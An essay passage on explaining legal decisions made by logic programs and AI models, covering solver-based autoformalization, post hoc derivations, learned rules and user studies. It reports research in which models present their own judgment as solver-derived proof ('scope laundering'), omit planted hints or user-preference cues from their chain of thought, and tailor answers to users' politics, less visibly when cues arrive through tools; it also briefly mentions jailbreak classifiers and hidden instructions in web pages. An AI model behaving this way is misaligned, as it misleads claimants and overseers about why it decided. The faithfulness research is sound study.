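A model can also output its own judgment as if it were the result of a formal proof. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, June 2026) studies this using confidentiality agreements. The task was to decide whether a given statement follows from an extract of an agreement, contradicts it, or does neither. Formally, a statement follows if the extract and the statement's negation cannot both be true. The program Z3 can test this once somebody has translated both into formulas.

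The existing answers to these questions reflected how people would normally read a contract, so the team relabelled several hundred of them by the stricter standard. For example, one agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that it covers spoken information. Under the stricter standard, that conclusion needs a further premise, that speech is one of these ways or forms, so the new label was "neither". The team changed 89 answers from "follows" or "contradicts" to "neither". Even people found the standard hard to apply, and two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

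Five models translated the extracts and statements into formulas. The team gave the formulas to Z3 and separately told each model to classify them by running the solver. All five scored higher when they classified the formulas themselves. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 83.0% on its own and 74.5% through Z3. The gap for Claude is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of wrong answers by type adds up to about 12% for Z3 and 20% for Claude, which would put Z3 ahead. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 64.2% on its own and 45.3% through Z3, but almost a quarter of its Z3 programs still didn't work after three repair attempts, and the team counted these as errors.

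A model can outperform the solver on the same formulas because it isn't limited to what they state. If a translation leaves out a necessary premise, Z3 correctly answers "neither". The model may infer what the contract means from the names in the formulas, supply the missing premise, and give the right answer for a reason that the formulas do not contain.

In many cases, a model's output stated that a conclusion followed or was contradicted when Z3, given the same formulas, could derive neither result. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% excluding invalid inputs). The formulas in these cases do not support the model's result, but a reader who sees them followed by a definite result would naturally assume that it came from them.

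The organisation can easily prevent this kind of false trace by running the solver and printing the solver's own output, which an auditor can check by running it again. (Whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is a separate and harder question.) But even a real proof can start from a premise that nobody agreed to. One translation of a clause requiring the parties to return materials on request added rules about permissions and about which duties outlast the contract. Z3 would treat these invented rules as part of the agreement, and a proof could rely on them.

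### Results that changed within a month

Many laws contain exceptions to exceptions, and language models have had trouble with them. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested eight models in 225 scenarios on British naturalisation, construction insurance and an invented law on spacecraft crews. Not every model took every part. In the spacecraft law, roughly, the chain of exceptions is:

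```
crew need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence
    UNLESS they are 60 or older
        (this exception does not apply to orbital missions)
    UNLESS they have at least 1,000 flight hours
```

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies under the last line. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got this case wrong in all three attempts, apparently because it treated the exception for experienced pilots as also depending on age. It failed 7 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios, and when the team ran each of those seven another ten times, it was wrong every time.

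In April the team repeated the test with the same instructions and the same model name, and Opus 4.6 failed only one scenario. On construction insurance, GPT-5.4 had failed 2 of 58 scenarios in March and now failed none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed eight scenarios on the spacecraft law, up from six. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a new version. The changes for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet are small enough to be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the change for Opus, which had made 70 consecutive errors.

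The authors' company, Aethis, makes the rule engine they compare with the models and is piloting it with immigration solicitors, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The engine scored 225 out of 225, but its own rules also supplied the answer key, so the score shows only that it was consistent with those rules. People had written the rules, and the engine received the facts as ready-made values, so the test involved no autoformalization. The authors have also withdrawn an earlier finding about GPT-5.4 and corrected another model's score from 27% to 64%, after discovering that the test software had cut off some of its answers.

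The instability still matters for explanations, because a language model may extract different facts the next time, even if the model's name hasn't changed. Stored rules and facts always give the same derivation, so a public body that wants to be able to repeat its decisions has to keep the extracted facts and the documents they came from. It should also record which model it used.

A second part of the Aethis study did include extraction, using 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal problems for language models. A model drafted the rules from the task descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts of each case, and the engine applied the rules. The combination got 900 cases right, against 871 for Sonnet alone. Its advantage was greatest on three tasks chosen because their rules had several parts, but the system's instructions for those tasks had also been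 adjusted using data that included the test cases. On the other six tasks, which were picked at random, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

The 49 wrong answers also came with complete derivations. On the task about hearsay, the rule of evidence on reporting what somebody said out of court, the system got 85 of 94 cases right when Sonnet extracted the facts and 81 when Claude Opus 4.7 did. The rules and the engine were the same both times, so changing only the model that extracted the facts changed some of the results.

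### Checking the model's work

One remedy is to make the model cite its source for each rule. In the Aethis system, every passage of the legislation carries a tag, and the model must attach the right tag to each rule it writes. Software then checks that the passage exists and stores a quotation from it. If the tag is missing or invalid, the software looks for the passage with the most similar meaning, which Simpson and colleagues admit may be a related but incorrect clause. A citation shows the reviewer where to look, but it wouldn't expose the mistake about marketing by itself, because Article 21 does contain the exception.

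Citations may be even more useful for facts. If Karim's trace had shown the line from his lease next to the date, he or an official would have seen the word "renewed". A missing fact has no line to quote, so the explanation should also list the documents the model read.

Test suites catch different errors. At Aethis, experts write test cases with the results they expect, including some that depend on exceptions to exceptions, and the rules have to pass them all before use. The company reruns the tests whenever the rules change. For the German lane rule, a single case with two lanes for traffic going straight ahead would reveal the confusion between "and" and "or". Such tests wouldn't have helped Karim, though, because they supply the facts instead of extracting them from a file. To test the extraction, the town would need real files, including some with renewed leases, in which people had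 already established the facts.

One can also translate a formula back into English and compare the result with the original text. To automate the comparison, a model can turn the new English text into a second formula, and a solver can check whether the two formulas are equivalent. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett that detects errors with such round trips. If the first translation of the lane rule contained "and", a literal translation back into English would too, and a lawyer comparing the texts could spot the change. But the automated check would miss the error if both formulas contained the same "and".

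Round trips also don't settle which unstated premises a translation may add. Wang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "neither" into a definite answer. A lawyer would then accept or reject each one. For the confidentiality agreement, the lawyer would have to decide only whether speech is a form of disclosure. The trace could show that premise as the lawyer's decision, which would be more honest than hiding it among the contract's clauses.

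Jurayj and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard, accepting an answer only if two separate attempts agreed. They compared the tax that GPT-4.1 calculated itself with the result of the program that used hand-written rules. The two agreed in 47 of the 100 cases, and all 47 answers were right. The other 53 would go to a human tax adviser. With only 47 accepted answers, a true error rate of up to about 6% could still have produced no errors. GPT-5's two attempts agreed in 76 cases, but in five of those both gave the same wrong amount.

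## Can a logic program explain a decision made by something else?

When GPT-4.1 and the Prolog program agreed on somebody's tax, a tax office could send the taxpayer the model's figure with the program's derivation attached. Every line of the derivation could be correct, but the model had worked out its figure separately. The derivation would be a post hoc explanation, one built after the decision by a different process.

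### Explaining a judge's verdict

Judges don't run encoded rules, but the tool described in *XAI-LAW* can construct a derivation for a verdict that a judge has already reached. Its builders, at the University of Udine, encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code by hand, including those on theft, robbery and personal injury. One of their rules, in near-English, is:

```
R commits snatch theft against V
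    if R steals C from V
    and R uses violence on C
    and not [R uses violence on V]
```

If the thief used violence on the victim, the crime is robbery. The choice between the two crimes can also depend on how firmly the object was attached to the victim's body, which nobody can measure objectively. The program therefore allows several levels of attachment and produces an answer set for each. To explain a verdict, the user adds it as a constraint. The solver discards every answer set that conflicts with the verdict, and xclingo or xASP builds an explanation from the remaining ones.

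This procedure looks for grounds that lead to a known result. Suppose a thief pulls a handbag from Lucia's shoulder, and the evidence doesn't show how tightly she was holding it. If the judge convicts him of robbery, the solver keeps the answer sets in which the bag was firmly attached, and the explanation can cite that. If the judge convicts him of snatch theft, the solver keeps the others, and the explanation can cite a loose hold. Both explanations would be valid under the encoded rules, but neither would show what the judge thought about how the bag was held.

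One of the paper's examples shows how much a derivation can differ from a court's reasons. In a 2019 case, the defendant held a woman still by pressing her head while he took her earrings, and Italy's Court of Cassation classified this as robbery. The encoded facts are that she owned the earrings, that the defendant snatched and took them, and that they were firmly attached, which the researchers assumed because earrings fasten to the lobes. The encoding omits the pressure on her head. A derivation of robbery from these facts therefore presumably rests on the attachment, although holding her still is the more obvious violence against a person.

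In another example, xclingo explains why Carlo is guilty of injuring Beatrice. The tree lists her skin lesion and his intent to harm her. Somebody entered that intent as a fact, though a judge might have spent most of the trial deciding whether he had it.

Sometimes the program and a court disagree, and the tool reports a contradiction. In one case the program concluded from the encoded articles that the crime was robbery, because the thief had injured the victim, but the court had convicted him of snatch theft. Two courts can also contradict each other. In 2008 the Court of Cassation treated neck pain as an illness, which matters for the crime of personal injury, but in 2022 a court in Bari treated it as mere pain. Under one principle of interpretation the higher court's ruling prevails, and under another the later ruling does. A judge in a new case would have to choose between them, and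 the encoded rules cannot explain that choice.

### Learning rules from past verdicts

The Udine team also wanted to capture rules that judges follow but that are not in the legal code. They used ILASP, a program for inductive logic programming, which infers rules from examples. Its inputs are the rules already known, a list of candidate rules, and a set of past cases. Each case consists of its facts, the conclusions that should follow from them, and those that should not. ILASP searches for the smallest set of candidates that, added to the known rules, gives the right conclusions in every case. It learned from one encoded judgment that a person who slaps another causes damage to them. The team marked conclusions that depend on learned rules, because past judgments in Italy are only suggestions and do not become part of the code.

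Three invented verdicts show why a learned rule may not be the judges' rule:

| Defendant | Slapped the victim | Left a bruise | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldo | yes | yes | yes |
| Bice | yes | yes | yes |
| Ciro | no | no | no |

"Convict anyone who slapped the victim" and "convict anyone who left a bruise" both fit all three verdicts. The rules are equally short, so a preference for short rules gives no reason to choose one over the other. They give opposite results for Dino, who slapped someone without leaving a mark. Aldo's judge may have cared about the slap and Bice's judge about the bruise, in which case either rule would misreport one judge's reason.

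A verdict on Dino would rule out one of these two rules, but real cases involve many more facts. With ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible cases. The team used about 22 judgments for most groups of articles, and these can settle at most 22 of the 1,024 cases. At least 1,002 can still go either way, so at least 2^1002 patterns of decision fit the same judgments. Preferring the smallest rule set eliminates nearly all of these patterns, but that preference comes from the software, and judges don't have to reason by the shortest rule.

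The list of candidate rules also matters, because people who write it in advance have already made most of the choices about what the judges' rule could be. For the articles on beatings and personal injury, the team ran ILASP once with 21 candidates and once with 93,996 generated from a list of permitted conditions. The smaller run took a quarter of a second and the larger about nine minutes. For some other articles, a generated list would have needed more memory than the computer had, so the team supplied the candidates directly.

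A judge can still use the tool to find possible grounds for a decision and check them, as the team recommends. The problem comes when someone presents the learned rules as the reasoning of judges who never saw them.

### Rules that imitate a neural network

The same kind of learning can produce rules for a trained model. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (2018) presents LIME-FOLD, a method that uses an existing tool, LIME, to estimate which features of a case mattered most to the model's output. LIME-FOLD collects these estimates for many cases and learns a logic program from them, with exceptions where needed. On a standard dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year, it produced 6 rules, compared with nearly 130 from an older rule learner, according to *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models*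 (2019). A successor, SHAP-FOLD, looks for cases that the model classified based on the same features and covers each group with one rule. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining* (2019) presents the resulting rules as an explanation of the overall behaviour of any black-box model.

Six rules are easy to read. To show that they describe the model, one would naturally count how often the rules and the model give the same answer. An experiment by Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, shows how little a high count can prove. They repeated and extended a study that Bench-Capon had published in 1993, using an invented benefit that pays elderly people's costs of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies by meeting six conditions:

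- being of pensionable age, 60 for women and 65 for men
- having paid at least four of the last five contributions
- being the patient's spouse
- not being absent from the United Kingdom
- having less than £3,000 in capital
- living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient

The researchers trained small neural networks on 2,400 invented applicants, half of them eligible. The networks were correct for about 99% of new applicants of the same kind. The researchers then built test cases in which every condition but one was certain to hold, so eligibility depended on that condition alone. The table gives rounded results for the simplest networks.

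| Training cases | Ordinary test | Only age and sex matter | Only distance matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, refusals usually fail several conditions | 99% | 52% | 50% |
| 50,000, refusals usually fail several conditions | 99.8% | 60% | 64% |
| 50,000, refusals fail exactly one condition | 99.6% | 99% | 97% |

Half the applicants in the distance test were eligible, so a network that approved everybody would score 50%. Bench-Capon's original networks had done that. They could still score well on ordinary cases because ineligible applicants in those cases failed 4.1 conditions on average. Anyone who failed the distance condition had usually failed another, and four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of the cases correctly.

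Suppose that Margaret, who is 70, lives 20 miles from the hospital where her husband is staying and meets all the other conditions. A network from the first row approves her application. A logic program with the six conditions also approves it and prints six grounds, including that she lives within 50 miles of the hospital. But the network would very probably approve her even if she lived 80 miles away. The program's derivation therefore justifies the award under the benefit's rules but gives an inaccurate account of why the network approved it.

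A program learned from the network's outputs might explain its decisions better than one written from the rules. It could contain only four of the six conditions, which would show an auditor that the network had missed two. Ordinary cases would hardly help to confirm this, because a program with four conditions and one with six give the same answer about 99% of the time. The auditor would need applicants who fail only on distance or only on age.

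Steging and colleagues found the same problem with real law. Two articles of the Dutch civil code require people to repair damage they have caused if, among other conditions, the wrongful act is imputable to them, for instance because they were at fault. The researchers described cases by ten yes-or-no facts and trained networks on 500 cases, which covered about a third of the 1,024 possible ones. The networks were 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary tests. When imputability was the only condition missing, the most complex networks still predicted a duty to repair the damage in 87.5% of cases, by the paper's count.

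The repeat of the 1993 study adds evidence that more data alone does not fix the problem, but that training cases designed to isolate each condition largely do. The networks were tiny and the cases artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. Designing tests that isolate each condition also requires knowing the conditions. For a model trained on an agency's past decisions, lawyers could write tests from the statute, but those tests would not reveal a condition that the model had learned from the officials' habits and that isn't in any statute.

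### Written reasoning and planted hints

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This can look much like a derivation in ordinary language. In Prolog, the answer depends on the steps. Without the fact that William had the right of abode, the program can no longer derive Peter's citizenship by the route in his tree. A language model generates both the reasoning and the answer, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the chain of thought by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), this dependence varied greatly from task to task.

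Another kind of experiment tests whether a model's chain of thought leaves out something that affected its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as the user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged that influence. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

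An official file could contain a hint such as a caseworker's note that a claimant is "probably lying". If a model refused the claim because of the note but its explanation cited only the residence rules, the claimant would spend the appeal arguing about residence instead of the note.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights. In the 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. This matters for claimants because a public body would normally send them only the final answer, and might not keep the chain of thought.

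The rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got acknowledgement rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The strictest method counted a case only if the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer, while the others needed little more than a mention. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. The 25% and 39% from the Anthropic experiment therefore can't be compared directly with the newer figures, but all of these results show that models sometimes don't mention something that influenced their answers.

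Models fail visibly far less often on ordinary questions than on artificial tests with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models, in separate conversations, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one of the commercial models, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. A logic program that compares two stored numbers with a single rule can't make this mistake, because it applies the same rule to the same numbers both times.

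The newest measurements come closer to how public bodies might use these models. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with public weights in August 2026. In one scenario, a county board must vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives evidence of the user's politics. This evidence is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it appears either in the user's message or in the results of a lookup tool. Among answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

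All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came through a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Since each question had only two sides, some answers will have matched the preference by chance, leaving nothing to record. But the evidence was worded identically in the message and the tool result, so the gap is still a warning for any office whose model retrieves letters and notes from a file.

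Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omitted hint may only show that a chain of thought is incomplete, since it has to compress an enormous calculation into a few paragraphs. Many chains of thought that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models. Hints also appear much more often when models can reason at greater length.

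The objection is right that derivations are incomplete too. Nadia's trace left out her income, but the program had never tested it, and a full derivation includes every condition its proof used. A chain of thought can leave out the thing that changed the answer, and a reader can't tell whether it has. Checking the stated steps with a logic program wouldn't help, because the steps can be valid even if the caseworker's note determined the answer.

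### When rules control what an AI agent may do

An AI agent is a language model that acts as well as writes, for example by sending messages or making payments. Developers often put a layer of fixed rules between the agent and the outside world, which permits or refuses each action and records why. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, describe a language for such rules. It is not Prolog, but its policies are also "if" rules, and the software produces a trace of every decision. In their example, an agent wants to pass a task to Jira, a program for tracking work. Slightly simplified, the trace is:

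```
gate:    outbound delegation
result:  allow, Jira
    jailbreak score         0.05
    personal data score     0.08
    Jira intent             0.0991
    Slack intent            0.0009
    authorised for Jira     yes
```

Separate machine-learning classifiers supply scores, and the rules compare them with fixed thresholds. The software generates the trace and the decision logic from the same source, so the trace can't describe rules other than the ones that ran.

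Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee has limits. If the classifier gives an actual jailbreak a score of 0.05, they write, the result is "a clean trace leading to a wrong decision". Karim's misread lease likewise led to a clean trace and a wrong decision about his rent allowance. The trace also cannot explain the classifier's score, because the classifier is usually a neural network.

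Even with perfect scores, the trace would explain only why the rules permitted the task to go to Jira. It would not include the agent's reason for proposing it. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, builds this separation into the design. Agents only propose actions, and a central component checks each proposal against rules that must always hold. Suppose the spending limit is $100,000, and one agent proposes to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. If the component accepts the first proposal, it must refuse the second, and the log records that the second would have broken the limit.

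That completely explains the refusal, but not why the second agent wanted $60,000. The reason might have been a genuine need, an error, or an instruction that somebody had hidden in a web page. Sterling proves that the limit holds whatever the agents propose, which is possible because the check doesn't depend on their reasons. The proof doesn't show that the limit is well written, and the component would enforce a bad limit just as strictly.

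A trace may leave out the reason that matters most to a claimant. Suppose an agent at a benefits office proposes to suspend Karim's payments, and the rule layer allows this because the office sent him a warning 14 days ago and he did not reply. The same rules would allow the office to suspend payments to everyone who ignored such a warning. If the agent proposed suspending only Karim's, the trace can't show why it chose him.

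One could require the agent to record its reasons too. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record of what an agent claimed, what evidence it offered and what checks followed, and would allow no lasting change without one. Chang and Chang present this as a better way to explain why a system accepted an action, but they have not yet tested it. Such a record would help an auditor check the evidence. But if a language model supplies the reasons, they can omit something that influenced the decision, just as a chain of thought can.

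### Is a legal justification enough?

Some people would reply that this asks too much of machines. When a caseworker refuses Elena's application for citizenship, the law requires grounds that support the refusal, but not evidence of what happened in the caseworker's brain. A court examines the stated grounds, and if they are lawful and the facts are right, the refusal will usually stand even if the caseworker was in a bad mood. On this view, a valid derivation from correct rules and true facts gives people what they would get from a good official, whatever happened inside the neural network.

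The argument is strongest for decisions where the rules allow only one result. Nadia had lived in the town for eight months and the rule required twelve, so refusing her was correct no matter what produced the refusal. But in such cases the logic program could have made the decision itself. If the town can use the program to derive every correct result, it has little reason to let a neural network decide first and then look for a derivation.

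Where the law does leave a choice, more than one result can have a valid derivation. The handbag case had a valid explanation for either verdict. A derivation found afterwards shows that the decision was permissible, but an applicant who lost wants to know why the official or the model chose that option. An official can be asked, and although the answer may be incomplete or self-serving, the official has some duty to apply the same reason to the next applicant. Nothing makes a network follow a derivation that separate software attached to its output. Margaret's letter would cite the distance rule, but the next day the network could approve a neighbour who breaks the same rule.

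A public body could connect the logic program to its decisions by issuing only those the program can derive. The program would then work like the rule layer around an agent. Margaret's neighbour would not receive the benefit, and the office would enforce the distance rule in Margaret's letter. This seems the best version of the argument, since the derivation would be part of the process that produces the decision. It still wouldn't explain why the network chose one permissible result over another.

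European law also treats automated decisions differently from human ones. The judges in CK's case required an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A credit agency that scored her with a neural network and sent her a derivation from a separate program would probably not comply, even if the derivation supported the refusal. French law requires an account of the operations that the administration carried out, so the steps of a program that took no part in the decision don't qualify.

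A human official's real reasons can also matter in law. An official who refuses applicants because of their ethnicity acts unlawfully even if each refusal could have been justified on other grounds. Suppose Nadia's town uses a neural network to choose which allowance recipients to investigate, and it mostly picks people with foreign names. A logic program then checks everyone it picked and stops payments only to those who have broken a rule. Everyone who loses the allowance receives a valid derivation, but people with other names who broke the same rules keep their payments. To discover this, an auditor would have to compare the people the network picked with those it didn't.

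## Do people understand these explanations and decide better with them?

An accurate trace can still be useless to the person who receives it. No published study seems to have given a logic program's trace to people affected by a legal decision and measured what they did with it, which would be the most relevant experiment. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) observe in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* that the explanations applicants receive rarely include the reasoning behind an automated decision, and this may be one reason such studies are missing. The existing evidence comes from auditors, students, online volunteers and a few lawyers, most of whom read explanations of something other than the application of a statute.

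These studies also measure different things. Mia's Robodebt trace, in which every sum is right and the $6,500 debt is unlawful, shows how far apart they are:

| Outcome | What a test on Mia would measure |
|---|---|
| Liking | Whether she finds the trace clear and convincing |
| Understanding | Whether she can work out what would change if she sent payslips |
| Spotting a wrong decision | Whether she notices the $1,000 she never earned in those fortnights |
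| Contesting it successfully | Whether she gets the debt cancelled |

Finding a trace clear, spotting an error in it and winning an appeal are separate outcomes. Mia could find the trace clear, follow every sum and pay because the sums are right, even though the $1,000 is false. She could also spot the false figure and still lose her appeal because she has no payslips. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* (Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1996) similarly separates how people use explanations, what they learn, how they perceive the system and how they judge.

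### Explanations that people accept

Ye and Johnson (1995) compared three kinds of explanation by showing 20 practising auditors the output of a simulated expert system for auditing, in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. For Nadia's refusal, a trace would show that she had lived in the town for eight months and needed twelve. A justification would explain why the residence rule exists, and an account of strategy would explain why the program checks residence before income.

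Ye and Johnson measured how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications had the greatest effect. This fits Clancey's complaint that MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them.

But greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where important decisions are hard to verify. A persuasive explanation of bad advice is especially dangerous in such fields. A good justification of the residence rule would make both Nadia's and Karim's refusals easier to accept, even though Karim's rests on a misread lease.

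A small survey in Merhout and Inclezan's *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (July 2026) has the same limit. The paper uses an answer set program that schedules nurses' shifts and incurs penalties for breaking policies. A user can ask why Howard is not on the day shift on 8 February. The software adds a constraint that puts him on that shift, runs the solver again and reports which policies the new schedule breaks. In this case, another nurse, Yanni, would lose her preferred shift. Of 12 people who read the explanation, nine found that it made sense at once and three had to reread it. Five wanted more information.

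The survey didn't test whether anyone could detect an error, and the explanation arguably contained one. It stated that with Howard on the day shift "all possible schedules would violate policies", but the solver had not established this. It could not finish the search, so the software stopped it once five seconds had passed without a new schedule and used the last one found. A note at the end warned that other schedules might break different policies, but it didn't mention that some schedule might break no policies.

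In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), benefits applicants said vague refusal letters left them unable to fix whatever was wrong. They liked a language-model assistant that explained why it considered each element of a case. This is good evidence that benefits applicants also want explanations, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake.

### Trees, text and understanding

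Studies of formal proofs come closer to measuring understanding. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four experiments with proofs in description logic, which defines concepts and the relations between them. In the first, 16 students with some training in logic each read four medical proofs, shown as a tree or as text, in a short or long version. They rated the short proofs easier in both layouts. When they ranked the four versions, the short tree did best and the long text worst.

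A larger experiment had 173 online participants, most of whom had never worked with formal logic. The proofs used invented words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One version began with the conclusion and let readers open the support beneath it, much like the "how" command in APES. Participants again tended to rank trees above text, but neither the layout nor the interactive features made a detectable difference to their scores on questions about the proofs. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, so low that the test could easily have missed a real effect. In a simpler version of the experiment with 108 people, the average was 2.30 out of 6, and there was no evidence that either layout was better.

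Alrabbaa and colleagues leave open whether people need the intermediate steps or would do as well with only a list of premises. For Nadia, the list would contain her moving date, her application date and the twelve-month rule. If the list worked as well as the full trace, a town would have a good reason to send it, and it would also suit the European demand for concise explanations. However, a crowdsourced test in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules.

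*Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes a test that could be adapted for legal traces. Its 16 participants, nearly all used to proofs of that difficulty, studied interactive formal proofs and written proofs with a chatbot. They then answered questions without looking at the material, including which steps depended on which and whether a premise was necessary. A claimant planning an appeal similarly needs to know whether the refusal would still stand without a particular line of the trace.

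### Spotting a rule that is wrong

People may understand a rule without noticing what it fails to prevent. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a set of rules for one team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy the rules or some permitted plan would lose. The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree.

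Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Since half the rule sets were valid, someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but showing the rules in English or as a tree made no significant difference.

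This result suggests that a lawyer who checks an encoding by reading it in plain English could miss its errors. The lawyer's task is easier in one respect, because the lawyer can compare the encoding with the statute, while Siu and colleagues' participants had to imagine every possible plan. But an encoding with a missing exception can look just as sensible as a rule that lets the other team win, which is another reason to test encodings on concrete cases.

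Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called such rules interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

### What lawyers made of explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts about explanations of an imaginary bank's credit decision. They collected nine questionnaires and interviewed six experts. The bank used a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees. The experts saw scores for how much each fact had contributed, examples of similar applicants with a different result, and a pair of rules, one for the actual decision and one for the opposite. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues couldn't conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' view of compliance depended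 heavily on whether an explanation would let customers exercise their rights.

Those rules imitated a model and cited no law, so the experts might have judged a derivation from a statute more favorably. Lay readers may not notice this difference. In *EUCA* (2021), some thought an AI system's decision rules were instructions that people had given it. That would be true of the British Nationality Act program, but not of rules that software had learned from a neural network's outputs.

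### Rewriting the trace with a language model

If people struggle with traces, a language model could put them into friendlier words. Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Explainable Law*, tried this with GPT-4 and CrossJustice, a Prolog system on the rights of suspects in European criminal proceedings. Mario, the defendant from the Logical English example, now faces a charge in Poland and doesn't speak Polish. Part of the trace under the EU directive on translation is, in paraphrase:

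```
Mario has the right to a translation, because
    the proceedings are in Polish, and
    the document is essential under article 3(2), because
        the document is a charge, and
    nothing shows that Mario understands Polish.
```

The team prompted GPT-4 for a summary of the law, a list of Mario's rights and the reasons for them, with the Prolog terms quoted alongside. They set the model's randomness to the minimum, repeated the runs and judged the results for correctness, form and completeness.

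The text was easy to read, but GPT-4 had merged two steps. It wrote that Mario had "essential documents related to the charge". In the trace, the document is essential because it is a charge. A reader of GPT-4's version could think that any important paper connected with the charge qualifies. When the trace applied Polish law instead, GPT-4 handled the same fact correctly, and the team saw no apparent reason for the difference. Giving GPT-4 the full legal text did not substantially improve its output. Billi and colleagues found no prompt that reliably preserved every condition, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the method preserves the validity of the reasoning.

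GPT-4 made another change that they don't list as an error. The directive allows an oral translation if this does not prejudice the fairness of the proceedings. The program had merely found no evidence of prejudice, but GPT-4 rewrote this as a statement that the fairness "is not prejudiced". If Mario wanted a written translation, his lawyer might have to dispute this point.

In *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications*, Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025) later divided such work into a chain of prompts, each using the previous answer, and gave GPT-4o a searchable store of reference texts. At first, the store introduced errors. While explaining a repayment under a loan contract, GPT-4o wrote that the lender "regains full control of the locker", because it had retrieved an example about renting lockers. The team then split the reference texts into smaller pieces,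 including 12 for the directive and about 100 for the Dutch code of criminal procedure.

After this, the explanation of Mario's rights in a Dutch case included every relevant step. It also added a right to complain about the quality of the translation, which article 3(5) of the directive grants but the trace doesn't contain. Billi and colleagues treat the addition as a sign that the system can find relevant law. Mario might well be glad to know about this right, but the program never derived it or checked its conditions, and he couldn't tell it apart from an addition taken from an outdated or irrelevant text. When GPT-4o explained the result under Dutch law, it didn't add a right to challenge a decision, although Dutch law grants one.

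Legal and IT experts judged the 2025 results but gave no numerical scores. Neither article reports a test on lay readers, for whom the rewriting is meant. *Rule2Text* (2025) did use human ratings to assess language models' explanations of logical rules. It found encouraging accuracy and clarity, but difficulties with complex rules.

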